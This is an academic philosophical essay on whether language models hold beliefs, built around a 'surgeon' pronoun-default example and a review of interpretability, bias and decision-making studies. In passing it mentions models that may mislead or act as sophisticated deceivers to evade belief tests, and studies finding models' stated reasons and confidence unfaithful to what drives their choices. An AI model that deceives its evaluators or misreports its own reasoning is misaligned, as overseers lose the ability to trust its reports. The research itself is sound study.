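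A change can also last within a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to present itself as a conscious being, and altered only the vectors stored for the model's own earlier words, leaving the text unchanged. When asked "who are you?", the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten before the edit, and a language model every time after it. They describe the experiment as preliminary, but a researcher could try a similar one with the surgeon by letting the model reflect, giving it a second story about a surgeon in the same conversation, and then altering the vectors stored during the reflection. If "he" was rare in the second story and became common again after the edit, those vectors had been suppressing the default.

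### Whether a persona ever had the default

A language model can write in the voice of many characters, including the assistant that answers users' questions. Beckmann and Butlin define a persona as a stable pattern of dispositions that we can recognise again and interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. They propose two further candidates for the bearer. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active, so if the model changes persona partway through, the conversation contains two minds in turn. On the model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a running model that produce one persona's behaviour, and the same mind is present wherever that persona is active.

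The model-persona view would allow standing beliefs, since the assistant persona lasts from one conversation to the next. But it implies that one mind can believe p in one conversation and not-p in another at the same moment, because users can tell it different things. The view also requires real boundaries between personas, and the evidence for those is partial. One study had three open models answer questions as 275 different characters and found that the resulting activations varied along surprisingly few dimensions. In Gemma 2 27B, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation. This structure is simple, but it could still be a continuum without boundaries.

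In the surgeon case, the model may write the story as a narrator and answer the question as the assistant. If these are two personas, the assistant's "no" doesn't override the default that produced "he", because only the narrator had that default. Similarly, a novelist's own views don't override her narrator's.

But the narrator may be too shallow to count as a persona. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish personas from roles, which are more superficial, and cite evidence that a model playing a historical figure such as Darwin keeps most of its representations of what is true. If the narrator is only a role, the "he" would be mimicry. The model would be writing what someone who assumed surgeons are men would write, but only because the role calls for it.

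We could test this by holding the model in its assistant persona while it writes. The study of 275 characters found a direction in the activations, the "Assistant Axis", that separates the usual assistant from more exotic characters. When a conversation was leading a model to claim consciousness, the researchers could prevent this by keeping its activations near the assistant end. If they did the same while the model filled the gap in the surgeon sentence, and "he" still came up 80 times in 100, that would suggest the assistant itself has the default. The reflective prompt would then be masking the assistant's own disposition, and we would not need the narrator to explain it.

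### The objection from instability

All of this assumes that we can say what a model believes in a given context. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that we can do so with much confidence. They accept an interpretationist standard, but they think models' beliefs depend on context far more than those of people or animals. A new prompt may change what a model believes, lead it to play a role, or give it a reason to mislead. These three cases can look alike to an observer.

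Smith and colleagues compared two kinds of prompt. Some put Gemini in an elaborate fictional situation, such as being a secret service agent guarding a secure facility under the White House. When a user then told it that it could stop role-playing and asked it about itself, it almost always went back to describing itself as Google's Gemini. Another prompt simply told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and the same request then rarely brought back its real identity. Telling Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have this lasting effect, which counts against the idea that it was only following instructions. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain statement seems to have changed Gemini's belief about which model it was.

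The same request could help with the surgeon example. After the reflective prompt lowers "he" to 10, a user could say, "You can stop being careful now," and ask for another sentence about the surgeon. If "he" went back to 80, the caution would look like a role the model had adopted for the user. If it stayed at 10, the model's view of the surgeon might really have changed for that conversation. The result would be ambiguous, though, because "stop being careful" could also work as an instruction to guess.

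Smith and colleagues mention two further difficulties. First, we can usually infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because we know roughly what it wants, but we know much less about what a model wants, if it wants anything. Second, when a person says one thing and does another, we tend to trust the action, but if a model only produces text, its story and its answer are both text, and it isn't obvious that we should treat the story as the action and the answer as talk.

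Chalmers replies to worries of this kind that a core of consistency is enough. A model can have many quasi-beliefs and still lack them in areas where its behaviour is too unstable. The results of Lampinen and colleagues fit this reply quite well, since the representations of general science hardly changed while those of the conversation's own topic reversed. The objection is strong against the claim that the trained model believes this particular surgeon is a man, because one line of text is enough to change the output. It is much weaker against the claim that the trained model has a default, because the model behaves consistently when that line is absent, which is the only case the claim covers.

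### When masking is a legitimate excuse

Someone who wants to keep the stronger claim can say that the model believes surgeons are men and that, all else being equal, it writes and reasons accordingly. When it doesn't, they can reply that all else wasn't equal. Dispositional accounts of belief need some clause of this kind, which is why Schwitzgebel's account excuses some deviations. But if every contrary output is explained as masking of the disposition, no evidence could show that the belief is absent.

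Someone could use the same reasoning to claim the opposite, that the model believes surgeons are women and that old novels in its training data mask this belief 80 times in 100. If both sides may invent a mask whenever they need one, then "he", "she" and "they" each fit both hypotheses equally well. By Bayes' theorem, an output changes our confidence in a hypothesis only if it is more or less probable on that hypothesis than on its rival, so none of these outputs favours either.

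Philosophers of science face the same problem with laws that hold only when other things are equal. Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed in 1995 that such a law isn't empty if an independent factor explains each of its failures, meaning a factor that also explains something else. Training for harmless answers could be such a factor for the surgeon model's denials, because it also explains why the model refuses dangerous requests. An unusual state of the model would count only if it also explained something besides the denials.

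This standard is still too weak. Critics replied that even the claim that all spheres conduct electricity, other things being equal, would meet it. A rubber ball doesn't conduct, but its molecular structure explains both why it doesn't and why it bounces. Yet there is no sign that being a sphere helps a thing conduct. In the surgeon model, replacing "person" with "surgeon" raises "he" from 50 to 80, which is a sign that "surgeon" helps produce "he".

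The best limit on the clause has three parts. There must be ordinary circumstances in which the default shows and the control doesn't. We must be able to identify the mask without relying on the output it is supposed to excuse. And the default must return when we remove the mask or test the model where the mask shouldn't apply. The reflective prompt meets all three requirements, since anyone can read it in the context and "he" returns to 80 without it. Training for harmless answers is harder to remove, but if it is masking the default, "he" and "Mr" should still be common in tasks that don't look like tests of bias.

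Suppose that, after further training, a model uses "he" no more often for "surgeon" than for "person" in any wording or translation, and that more training on unrelated text doesn't bring the difference back. We should then conclude that the model has lost the default. Someone could still say that the training has completely masked the belief, but they could no longer name a condition in which it would show.

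## Whether overridden defaults still explain behaviour

A reflective prompt overrides a default only in the conversations that contain the prompt. Suppose that a tenth of the surgeon model's tasks include a line like "Don't assume anything the text leaves open". With the figures used so far, the number of times the model writes "he" in 100 tasks is

0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 10 = 73.

Someone who always bets on "he" will be right 73 times in 100. Someone who also knows which tasks contain the prompt, and bets against "he" in those, will be right 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 90 = 81 times. So knowing about the override adds only 8 correct bets to the 73 that come from knowing the default.

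If the prompt also lowers "he" to 10 for "person", the control sentence gets 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 = 46 in the same mix of tasks. The default for "surgeon" then accounts for 27 of the 73 pronouns, and a general preference for "he" accounts for the other 46. The share of tasks with the prompt, one tenth, is also invented, and each further tenth would remove seven more pronouns. Even a model that always reasons before it answers may not reconsider the surgeon's sex, because it can reason at length about how to end the story instead.

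If an overridden default still explains what a model writes, that is a reason to call it a belief, because we usually explain what people do by citing their beliefs. The strength of that reason depends on what kind of explanation the default provides.

### Predicting, causing and making reasonable

A woman's belief that it is raining lets us predict that she will take an umbrella, helps cause her to take one, and shows why taking one makes sense if she wants to stay dry. A falling barometer does only the first of these, since it predicts a storm without causing it. Pepper can cause a sneeze, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to sneeze.

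Donald Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that a reason explains an action only if it causes it. He later pointed out that causing the action isn't enough. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the movement and would have made it reasonable, but he didn't let go for that reason.

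In the surgeon case, the fact that a model is OLMo-2-1B predicts "he", whatever the sentence is about. An attention head that carries information from "surgeon" to the gap may help cause "he". A conclusion that the surgeon is a man could also make the pronoun reasonable, provided the model aims to describe the surgeon correctly. The argument for calling the default a belief then runs as follows:

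1. The default explains much of what the model writes when nothing prompts it to reflect.
2. It explains this as a belief would, by predicting the model's outputs, helping to cause them, and making them reasonable in the light of the model's aims.
3. Any state that explains behaviour in this way is a belief.
4. The default is therefore a belief, even though reflection can override it.

Interpretationists would accept something close to the third step. Bratman's builder is a problem for that step, because he doesn't believe the high estimate he accepts, yet it predicts his budget, helps cause it and makes it reasonable. A defender can reply that the estimate explains only the budget, while a belief would also explain what the builder says to his wife and how much he would bet on the final cost. The argument therefore works only if the default explains behaviour across many different tasks.

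Attributing beliefs to a system requires more than successfully predicting its behaviour. Wilder points out in his newsletter that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, and that we can explain any behaviour by attributing sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences. He thinks such attributions are worthless without some standard for how a rational agent's beliefs and actions fit together.

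### Bias that survives explicit tests

Stereotyped defaults seem to affect more than single words. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first confirmed that GPT-4 does well on explicit tests. When a question about people didn't contain enough information to answer, GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time, much as the surgeon model answers no. They then gave eight models from 2023 and 2024 two indirect tests covering 21 stereotypes.

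In the word association test, the model assigned each word in a list to one of two groups. In one reply, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black". In the other test, the model made decisions. For example, it wrote short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop, although it overwhelmingly disagrees with the statement that women are bad at managing people. On each test, the models showed a significant bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes.

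With tens of thousands of answers, even a tiny average bias will be statistically significant. We can estimate the size of the bias by dividing the reported t statistic by the square root of the number of answers. For word associations this gives a moderate bias of about 0.42 standard deviations (76.39 / √33,600), and for decisions roughly half that, about 0.22 (36.25 / √26,529). *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (2024), a commentary on an earlier version of the work, warns that such sizes also depend on which prompts researchers sample and how they measure variation, and that there is no agreed standard for either.

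The decision test is more relevant to the argument, since giving Ben the management workshop would be reasonable for someone who believed that men manage better. But the model had to give each person a different workshop, so even a very slight leaning could decide the result. The test therefore shows only which way the model leans. The model also wrote the profiles. If it had already described Ben as a team leader, that was a good reason to choose him for management, and the choice itself didn't require a general belief about men.

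The basic pattern extends beyond the models that Bai and colleagues tested. Apsel and Jones found strong stereotyped associations in Claude Opus 4.1 when it answered without reasoning. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why good answers on explicit tests don't carry over to implicit ones. Sun and colleagues found that training models to follow human values increased their implicit bias about race. When the context was ambiguous, the trained models failed to represent race in their early layers, unlike models without that training. Sun and colleagues think this probably leaves the models' safeguards inactive. On this account, a model gives the stereotyped answer without evaluating the stereotype, because it doesn't represent the question as being about race and so nothing triggers the answer it would give on an explicit test.

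### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

Word associations are a poor test of whether beliefs explain a model's behaviour, because a mere link between words would produce them too. Smolin and Wilder used decisions that depend on an unknown fact. They tested nine models, from Google's small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, in three domains with 500 cases each. In the first, the model read a patient's profile and had to judge whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and had to judge whether a certain player was one. In the third, it read about two conditions of a social science experiment and had to judge which produced the higher average result.

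Every case came with 16 separate prompts. Three were about how likely the fact was, and asked for a number, a range or a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for decisions. One of these was plain, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 presented the same choices in three framings:

- Act if the probability is at least t.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains r points if the fact holds and loses 1 point if it doesn't.
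- Decide, given that wrongly failing to act costs r times as much as wrongly acting.

Someone who gives the fact a probability of p expects to gain pr − (1 − p) points from the bet, which is positive when p is greater than 1/(r + 1). When r = 2, that is one third, so the bet, a threshold of 33.3% and a cost ratio of 2 should all lead to the same decision.

Smolin and Wilder supposed that one number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. They tied z to the probability P of acting with the formula

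ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β ln(z / (1 − z)), where β is positive.

The ratio of α to β fixes the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to act or not, and β fixes how sharply its behaviour changes around that point. If that point is one third and β is 2, the model acts 20% of the time when its degree of belief, z, is 0.2 and 80% of the time when z is 0.5. If β is 0.5, the figures are 41% and 59%, so its degree of belief has little effect on whether it acts. The formula partly answers Wilder's worry about bizarre beliefs because it requires that a higher degree of belief always make acting more likely. Without any such limit, one number could encode any pattern of answers.

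To test the idea, Smolin and Wilder estimated z for new cases from the probability answers alone and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success by concordance. For pairs of patients in which the model chose to screen only one, concordance is the proportion in which the prediction ranks that patient higher, so guessing gives 0.5. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. For the best models, predictions remained accurate when the formula was fitted on two domains and two framings, then applied to the third domain and the third framing.

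The weaker models were also more sensitive to framing. They often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the choice was framed as a bet, even though the payoffs called for the same decision. These differences had largely disappeared in the strongest model. Smolin and Wilder think it is still useful to describe the weaker models as having degrees of belief, because their answers rise and fall together, but not to describe those degrees as probabilities.

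A single stated probability was a good measure of z. For the best models, its predictive success above chance was over 90% of that achieved by all the other answers combined. For instance, if the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the share would be 0.37 / 0.40, or 92.5%, since chance is 0.50. The share was considerably lower for weak models.

These results are better evidence than anything in the research on bias that strong models' beliefs explain their behaviour. One state predicts many different answers and also makes them reasonable, since a model that thinks kidney disease is fairly likely has a reason to recommend screening. But we can learn little about defaults from them, because all the prompts told the model to give its reasoning before its answer. So z describes a view the model reached after thinking, and a default might differ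 from it.

Smolin and Wilder also tried using two numbers instead of one, and the predictions did not improve. This is limited evidence against a model's having one belief for quick answers and another for considered ones, because a second number can help only if some of the prompts draw on a second belief, and prompts that all call for reasoning may never do so. To test this in the surgeon case, researchers could use several hundred descriptions of people at work. Half the tasks would be quick, like filling in a pronoun or addressing an envelope, and half would ask the model to reason about the person's sex. If one number predicted both kinds of answer, the default and the considered view would be two expressions of the same degree of belief. If predicting each kind required its own number, the default would explain the quick answers separately.

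### What a stretch of reasoning adds

Smolin and Wilder also examined how much the reasoning contributes. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, without stating a probability. Each model then continued from the end of each piece five times, giving a probability each time, for a total of 750 answers per model in each domain.

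About half of the variation in the model's answers to the same case came from which piece of reasoning it happened to write. If the reasoning only put into words a view already fixed by the weights and the case, answers that followed the same piece of reasoning should vary as much as answers that followed different pieces. The model's degree of belief therefore depended partly on how it thought the case through on that occasion.

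In a second version, they gave all 16 prompts after each piece of reasoning. Answers that followed the same piece generally predicted each other better than answers that followed different pieces, sometimes much better. Answers that followed different pieces still predicted each other to some extent, and Smolin and Wilder conclude that instances of one model tend to have similar beliefs. But part of the similarity must come from the case, since any competent reader will think kidney disease is more likely in a 70-year-old with high blood pressure than in a healthy 25-year-old. To find out how much comes from the weights, we would need to know how well a different model's answers predict this model's answers.

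So a model's answer after reasoning is an unreliable guide to its default. Suppose the surgeon model reasons and then gives a 40% probability that the surgeon is a man. It may have reached that figure in any of several ways, none of which need resemble the process that fills the gap with "he".

### Stated beliefs that leave something out

A stated probability can predict decisions well and still omit some of what guides them. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, propose two conditions that a stated belief should meet if it is to explain what a model does. It should include everything the model's decisions reveal about the unknown fact, and the decisions should shift steadily as it rises. The first condition can be written

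a ⊥ θ | p,

which means that once we know the stated probability p, the action a carries no further information about the true state θ.

For example, a model might give a group of patients the same 30% chance of heart disease. If 45% of those it diagnoses with the disease have it, but only 20% of the others do, then its diagnoses draw on information that the 30% estimate leaves out.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1, and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. They asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations so that neither could influence the other. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decision carried some information about the patient beyond the stated probability, though usually not much. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 15% on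 average for Llama and by 5% or 6% for the others. The results fit the second condition better. Decisions shifted clearly in the right direction in nine combinations, and only Llama on childhood fevers clearly violated the condition.

Yamin and colleagues prove that, on the tested cases, an agent that meets both conditions behaves exactly like some roughly rational agent who really has the stated belief. They note that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass, so the tests can show that a stated belief doesn't explain a model's decisions, but they can't show that the model has that belief.

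The method suits the surgeon case well. Researchers could take biographical passages about real surgeons and remove every sign of their sex. They would ask the model for the probability that the surgeon is a man in one conversation, and have it continue the passage in another. If the model wrote "he" more often for the surgeons who were men, even among those it had given the same probability, the default would contain information that the model's considered answer lacks. It would also explain the pronouns better than any of the model's statements about them.

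### Bets and searches that contradict stated confidence

Other experiments found much larger gaps. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked the models how likely various future events were, then showed them the odds on a prediction market and told them to bet in line with their beliefs.

Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.8 and the market price implies 0.6. A dollar bet on the event returns $1.33 on average (0.8 / 0.6), and a dollar bet against it returns 50 cents (0.2 / 0.4), so the model should bet on the event. The highest rate at which any model chose the side favoured by its stated confidence, in any condition, was 79%, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side in a majority of cases.

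Bets on the wrong side are hard to explain by a model revising its probability after seeing the market's, though such a revision could be reasonable. A model that starts at 0.8 and moves most of the way to the market's 0.6 should still bet on the event, only less. A simpler explanation is that the models sometimes bet on the outcome to which they gave the higher probability instead of the one the market had underpriced. If a model's probability is 0.6 and the market's is 0.8, the model should bet against the event even though it is likely. Pal and colleagues had first checked that nearly all the models could bet sensibly on a fair coin, but that check would not expose this mistake because both sides of a fair coin are equally likely.

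The bets were at least consistent with each other. When Pal and colleagues changed how the models should value winnings, the direction of the bets in the two versions still correlated at around 90%. A defender of defaults might attribute this pattern to a steady state that differs from the model's stated confidence, and call that state the real belief, but making the same mistake about odds every time would also produce it.

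In one further experiment, the models could look up answers they were unsure of, and in another, a user told them they were wrong. They tended to search more and back down more when their confidence was low, but the connection was only moderate, and for some models searching had almost nothing to do with confidence. Models whose confidence matched their accuracy better were hardly more consistent. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that the newest strong models have much smaller gaps between confidence and behaviour, though their study used different tasks and always had the models reason first.

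*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a more specific failure. Models often stated their uncertainty accurately but didn't use it to limit their losses, and they behaved as if mistakes hardly mattered, even when the penalties were severe. On Ross and Schroeder's account, this looks like a default belief, since someone who says "60%" but acts without allowing for error is treating the proposition as true. It could equally be a habit of always giving an answer, which would produce the same behaviour whatever the proposition. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) also finds, in a game with hidden information, that a model's move need not match the belief it states at the time.

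### The reason given and the reason that worked

Another way to find out what explains a model's behaviour is to ask the model. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) compared the reasons models gave with what influenced their choices. Models from four families chose between two options, such as two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety and two other attributes. Each attribute was rated low, medium or high, and each option was better than the other on at least one. For drugs, the model had to pick the one that would do most for patients over five years and name the attribute that mattered most.

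Freedman and Toni estimated a weight for each attribute from 400 problems per theme, then multiplied each weight by the difference between the options on that attribute. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1. Drug A is one level better than drug B on efficacy but two levels worse on safety, and the drugs are otherwise equal. Efficacy then contributes 1.5 in favour of A, and safety contributes 2 in favour of B. The model will probably choose B, and safety is the driver of that choice.

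The weights predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on new problems, but the attribute a model named was the driver in only 61.0% of cases. Some of these mismatches hardly matter, since the top attribute is hard to name when two are nearly tied. The named attribute differed from the driver 42% of the time when the two leading attributes were closest, and 11% of the time when those two were furthest apart.

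To check that the weights weren't just a summary of past choices, Freedman and Toni intervened in 314 cases where the named attribute and the driver differed. Deleting the information about the driver changed the model's choice in 59.2% of these cases, while deleting the information about the named attribute changed it in 36.0%. So the attribute the model named often had some influence, but less than the driver, which it hadn't mentioned.

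Half of the settings in the study had reasoning switched off or set low, which makes these choices better evidence about defaults than Smolin and Wilder's prompts. In the published figures for the two GPT-5 models and Qwen, the stated reason matched the driver an average of 59% of the time with reasoning off or low and 70% with it on. For Ministral, whose two settings used differently trained versions of the model, agreement fell from 56% to 44%. Reasoning may bring a model's account of itself closer to what guides it, but evidently not always.

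The prompt set the aim, so a large weight on safety can express the view that safe drugs do most for patients over five years. This is a reply to the objection that these weights are more like values than beliefs. Freedman and Toni claim only a weak form of "superficial belief", limited to the kind of decision they studied, because the priorities varied with wording and they didn't show that the models used them anywhere else. In the surgeon case, too, the model's own explanation of a pronoun, such as "I was following the usual convention", may not give the actual cause.

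### The pull of a losing answer

Deleting information from a prompt shows what the model responds to, but not which internal state produces the response. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, intervened inside Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. They were testing for one proposed indicator of consciousness, which requires that beliefs guide an agent's actions, but they do not claim that the models are conscious.

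They set up conflicts between an answer the model had learned and a false answer given in the prompt. For example, a prompt stated that George Auriol worked in London and then asked where he worked, although the model had learned that he worked in Paris. While the model reasoned, they copied its internal state at many points into a separate run, where the model continued the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x" with the copied state in place of x. If the text that followed mentioned Paris, they counted Paris as present in that state. Their measure is the share of states in which the learned answer was present minus the share in which the false answer was present.

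Gemma's typical score was 0.45 when the prompt didn't contain the wrong answer, 0.34 when the prompt mentioned it in passing, and −0.35 when the prompt asserted it. Llama's score stayed positive, at 0.21, even when the prompt asserted the wrong answer. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues next took a state in which the losing answer was present and added it to the model's activations at intervals during its reasoning. Depending on the model and task, this moved the final probabilities towards the losing answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. They counted any movement towards that answer, so these figures don't mean that the model changed its answer that often.

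An overridden default could work in this way, still influencing the output even though another answer wins. But the study gives limited support for calling it a belief. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a representation of a concept that emerges in response to the input, and a concept isn't a proposition. A model can represent London because it is denying that Auriol worked there. They average over all of the reasoning to reduce the effect of such passing mentions, but the drop from 0.45 to 0.34 shows that even a neutral mention has some effect. If "man" were active in the surgeon model and amplifying it produced more "he", that would show that the representation can cause the pronoun, but not whether the model had concluded anything about the surgeon.

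### Alief, habit and association

Each of these findings is compatible with a state that explains behaviour without being a belief, and philosophers and psychologists have described several.

One possibility is what Gendler calls an alief. *Alief and Belief* (2008) describes it as an automatic cluster of a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act, which surroundings can set off. We can use the alief of the visitors on the glass walkway to predict their trembling. It causes the trembling without making it reasonable, and evidence of safety doesn't remove it. Nobody knows whether a model has anything like the feeling, but researchers can test the rest of the account. An alief-like default should survive the information that every surgeon at the hospital is a woman, even if the model repeats that information correctly. If the default responds to this information, and not just to the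 word "woman", it isn't an alief.

A habit links a cue directly to an action. Someone who has moved her kitchen bin may keep walking to the old corner for weeks, even though she knows where the bin is now. Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed actions in animals by making the goal unattractive. For example, after a rat learns to press a lever for food, experimenters make the food unpleasant by pairing it with illness. If the rat was pressing to get the food, it presses less, but after very long training it may keep pressing out of habit.

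A similar test would work for the surgeon model. A user could ask for a story whose narrator gets every character's sex wrong. If the model takes the surgeon to be a man and follows the instruction, it should write "she". A habit of writing "he" after "surgeon" would still produce "he". The test needs a control in which the text states the surgeon's sex, to check that the model can follow such an instruction.

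Association is the hardest rival explanation to exclude because it can produce the same outputs as inference in so many ways. But an association between "surgeon" and "man" only makes maleness more likely near the word, without settling who is male. Researchers could therefore compare how often a model fills the gap with "he" in "The surgeon closed the door, then ... phoned the family" and "The surgeon's neighbour closed the door, then ... phoned the family". If the word "surgeon" makes "he" more common to the same degree in both sentences, the association explains the result. If it does so only when the surgeon is the one phoning, the model is attributing maleness to a particular person, which is much closer to how a belief works.

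### Patchy endorsements

A default might pass some of these tests and fail others. Neil Levy argues in *Neither Fish nor Fowl* (2015) that people's implicit attitudes are like this, and calls them "patchy endorsements". He thinks they are more than associations because they seem to have propositional content and sometimes respond to reasons, but that they respond to too few reasons and take part in too few inferences to be beliefs.

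Experiments on people give mixed results. Pablo Briñol and his colleagues found that strong arguments for hiring more black professors changed people's automatic evaluations more than weak arguments did, although both contained many positive words about the same group. An association should be affected by the words but not by the quality of the argument. But Aiden Gregg, Beate Seibt and Mahzarin Banaji (2006) led people to like one invented tribe and dislike another, then told them that the two descriptions had been switched by mistake. People revised what they said about the tribes, but their automatic preferences changed little.

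If the surgeon default is a patchy endorsement, it can explain the pronouns and even make some of them reasonable. But a state can explain behaviour partly as a belief would without being one, so the argument still fails at its third step. A critic can answer that ordinary beliefs are patchy too, as Marley-Payne's example of words ending in "-eny" showed. Schwitzgebel would probably describe the same mixed pattern as a case in between believing and not believing, so some of this disagreement is about how far the word "belief" applies.

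How far an explanation extends to untried tasks is not just a matter of words. If the model believes that the surgeon is a man, we can use that belief to predict what it will do in tasks involving an envelope, a changing room or a detective story. If it endorses the claim in only some tasks, we have to test each one. Smolin and Wilder ran a demanding version of this test on considered judgements. They used their formula to predict answers in a new domain and framing, and the predictions held for the strongest models. A default would support the same kind of explanation if its strength in a few quick tasks, measured without prompting the model to reason, predicted the model's behaviour in very different quick tasks.

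## Which state is the belief when default and reflection conflict

If the surgeon default passed that test, the model would still answer, when asked, that the surgeon could be a woman. It would then have two states that are serious candidates for its belief. Philosophers have argued about a similar case, Schwitzgebel's Juliet, who has studied the evidence and sincerely affirms that the races are equally intelligent but acts as if they were not.

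In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010), Schwitzgebel describes a professor, Juliet, whose racial bias extends beyond her grading. When she looks around a new class, none of the black students looks bright to her. On a hiring committee, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is intelligent, and she expects less wit from a black cashier. She may know this about herself and try to correct it, but she can't watch for it all the time.

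The surgeon case so far is milder than Juliet's, because the model could say "That doesn't follow" and still think the surgeon is probably a man. For a conflict as strong as Juliet's, suppose the model treats the surgeon's sex as settled while it writes. It puts the letter in the men's box, and in a detective story it clears a female suspect because the surgeon did it. But whenever someone asks, it says the surgeon's sex is an open question.

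### Believing what one affirms

Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler would say that Juliet believes the races are equal, because both connect belief with the part of our thinking that responds to evidence and argument. Zimmerman adds that we don't treat people as ignorant when their habits lag behind their judgement. If a man absent-mindedly carries his rubbish to where the bin used to be, nobody argues with him about where it is now. Giving Juliet a reading list on race and intelligence would be just as pointless, since she already knows what it would teach her. Likewise, there is no point in telling the surgeon model that women can be surgeons, because it already gives that answer.

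Schwitzgebel replies that our reactions to such people are mixed. We can fairly tell Ben, who drives toward the closed bridge, that he was stupid to think it was open. We can also criticise Juliet for her assumptions about her students, and a good argument at the right moment might interrupt a biased reaction. Like Marley-Payne, Schwitzgebel doubts that only considered judgements follow the evidence. Juliet's egalitarian judgement is tied to her liberal politics, and he suspects that many liberals would be slow to give it up if there were good evidence against it.

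Gendler could answer that a habit changes gradually through repeated experience, while a judgement can change as soon as a person understands a single sentence. This distinction is reasonable, but it may not help her here. If the model's default of treating a surgeon as a man disappeared as soon as it read that the hospital's surgeons were all women, that default would change in the way she expects of a belief.

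Schwitzgebel agrees with Gendler that the visitors who tremble on the glass walkway believe it will hold, because their trembling is a narrow exception and they don't go on to draw conclusions from the idea that it won't. Juliet, however, draws conclusions about one student after another from the view she disavows. So the case that a model believes what it affirms is strong if its default affects only a pronoun, and much weaker if the model uses its assumption about the surgeon's sex to solve a murder.

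### Believing what one acts on

David Hunter takes the opposite view because, like Stalnaker and Marcus, he ties belief to action. On his account, Juliet believes that black people are less intelligent, even though she rejects that belief. Hunter calls such beliefs alienated and compares them to a smoker's desire for a cigarette, when it is a desire she wishes she didn't have.

This verdict is useful to people who have to deal with Juliet. A black student advising a friend about Juliet's class could fairly say that Juliet doesn't think black people are as smart as white people. Schwitzgebel finds this appealing because Juliet's reflective moments are rare. He also worries that if we count as beliefs only what people affirm, we will too easily think ourselves free of prejudice. His paper *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* makes a similar case for attending to how people act and react overall.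 A developer who counted only the surgeon model's considered answers could make the same mistake and stop looking for bias in its stories.

One objection to Hunter's view is that nobody says "I believe that black people are less intelligent, and that belief is false", which sounds almost as absurd as G. E. Moore's example, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Hunter can reply that such sentences are absurd to say but can still be true, since it can easily be raining without my believing it. The objection is even weaker for language models. Zheng and colleagues tested twelve models on sentences like Moore's. The models mostly recognised that the sentences were odd, but they seemed to be recalling a rule about them instead of working out what the speaker must believe. We therefore learn little about what a model believes if it refuses to say "The surgeon is a man, but I don't believe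 it."

A more serious difficulty is that affirming something is also a way of acting. Juliet's egalitarian judgement affects how she argues and how she reacts to openly racist remarks, so in these respects she doesn't act as if black people were less intelligent. The surgeon model's answers are also part of what it does. Hunter could say that the default is the belief because it guides more of what the model does, but then what the model believes would depend on what users ask for. If a company switched from using the model to write novels to using it to answer exam questions, the model's belief about surgeons would change even though the model hadn't. Counting everything the model *would* do if asked avoids this problem, but only if we can say how much each possible task should count.

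### Believing both

The philosopher Brie Gertler seems to hold that Juliet believes the races are equal and also believes they aren't, perhaps because either sincere affirmation or a general pattern of spontaneous reactions is enough for belief. Schwitzgebel objects that saying this only causes confusion. We need to know in what respects she believes each.

Theories of fragmentation are meant to supply this detail. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis recalled once believing that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These three beliefs can't all be true, though any two of them can. Lewis suggested that he had relied on different fragments of his beliefs in different situations, and never on the whole set at once.

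Andy Egan, in *Seeing and Believing* (2008), argues that fragmentation can be useful even for a mind with unlimited processing power. If some processes, such as perception, produce beliefs automatically and are sometimes wrong, keeping those beliefs separate from the others limits the effects of their errors. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, in *Fragmentation and Information Access* (2021), describe a fragmented person by listing what information she can use for each purpose. A list for the surgeon model would include "the surgeon is a man" for writing stories and sorting letters, and "the surgeon's sex is open" for answering questions.

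Schwitzgebel asks how the parts of a divided mind communicate and how many beliefs they duplicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar problem for the theory that beliefs are like maps. A single map can't easily show a river both north and south of a mountain, so a person with inconsistent beliefs would need several maps and some way to relate them.

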